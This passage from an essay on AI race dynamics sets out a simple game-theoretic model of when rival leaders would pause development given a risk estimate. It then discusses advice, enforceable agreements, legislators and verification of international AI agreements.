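A leader who sees no risk will race whatever her rival does, as in the arms race described earlier. If a trusted adviser convinces her that the risk is one in three, she will prefer to wait as long as she thinks her rival is more than 50% likely to wait too. Each leader then needs reassurance that the other will wait, but neither has a reason to race while the other keeps waiting. If the true risk is 10%, both will race even with perfect advice. To stop them, an agreement would need an enforceable penalty for racing worth more than 0.8, or more than 2 if they had no warning of the risk.

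With these numbers, advice alone can be enough once the risk is above one in six. This makes it plausible that, as Finnveden guesses, countries would find a way to stop if everyone put the risk at 20%, though a leader who cared more about winning would need a stronger warning. Good advice also makes agreements easier to enforce, because people who understand the danger expect to gain less from cheating.

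In 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies probably lacked an enforceable agreement more than they lacked advice. Several of them had already said that the industry should slow down, so another general warning would have told them little. A credible estimate of the risk might still have mattered, because a leader who thinks the risk is 10% may act quite differently from one who thinks it is a third. Unfortunately, even the best forecasters have done badly at predicting AI progress.

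Legislators, by contrast, can bind every company in their country at once, so they don't have to wait for competitors to trust one another. If they fail to act because they don't believe the danger is serious, better advice may help. It won't help much if they understand the danger but they or their donors would rather win.

An agreement between rival countries would also need ways to check that both were keeping it. Import AI reports several policy ideas for automated AI research, including making that research more transparent and developing verification technology faster. An AI adviser could help negotiators draft the terms, and perhaps show each side that the other had good reasons to comply. But a government is unlikely to rely on an adviser its rival trained, so it would probably still want inspectors.
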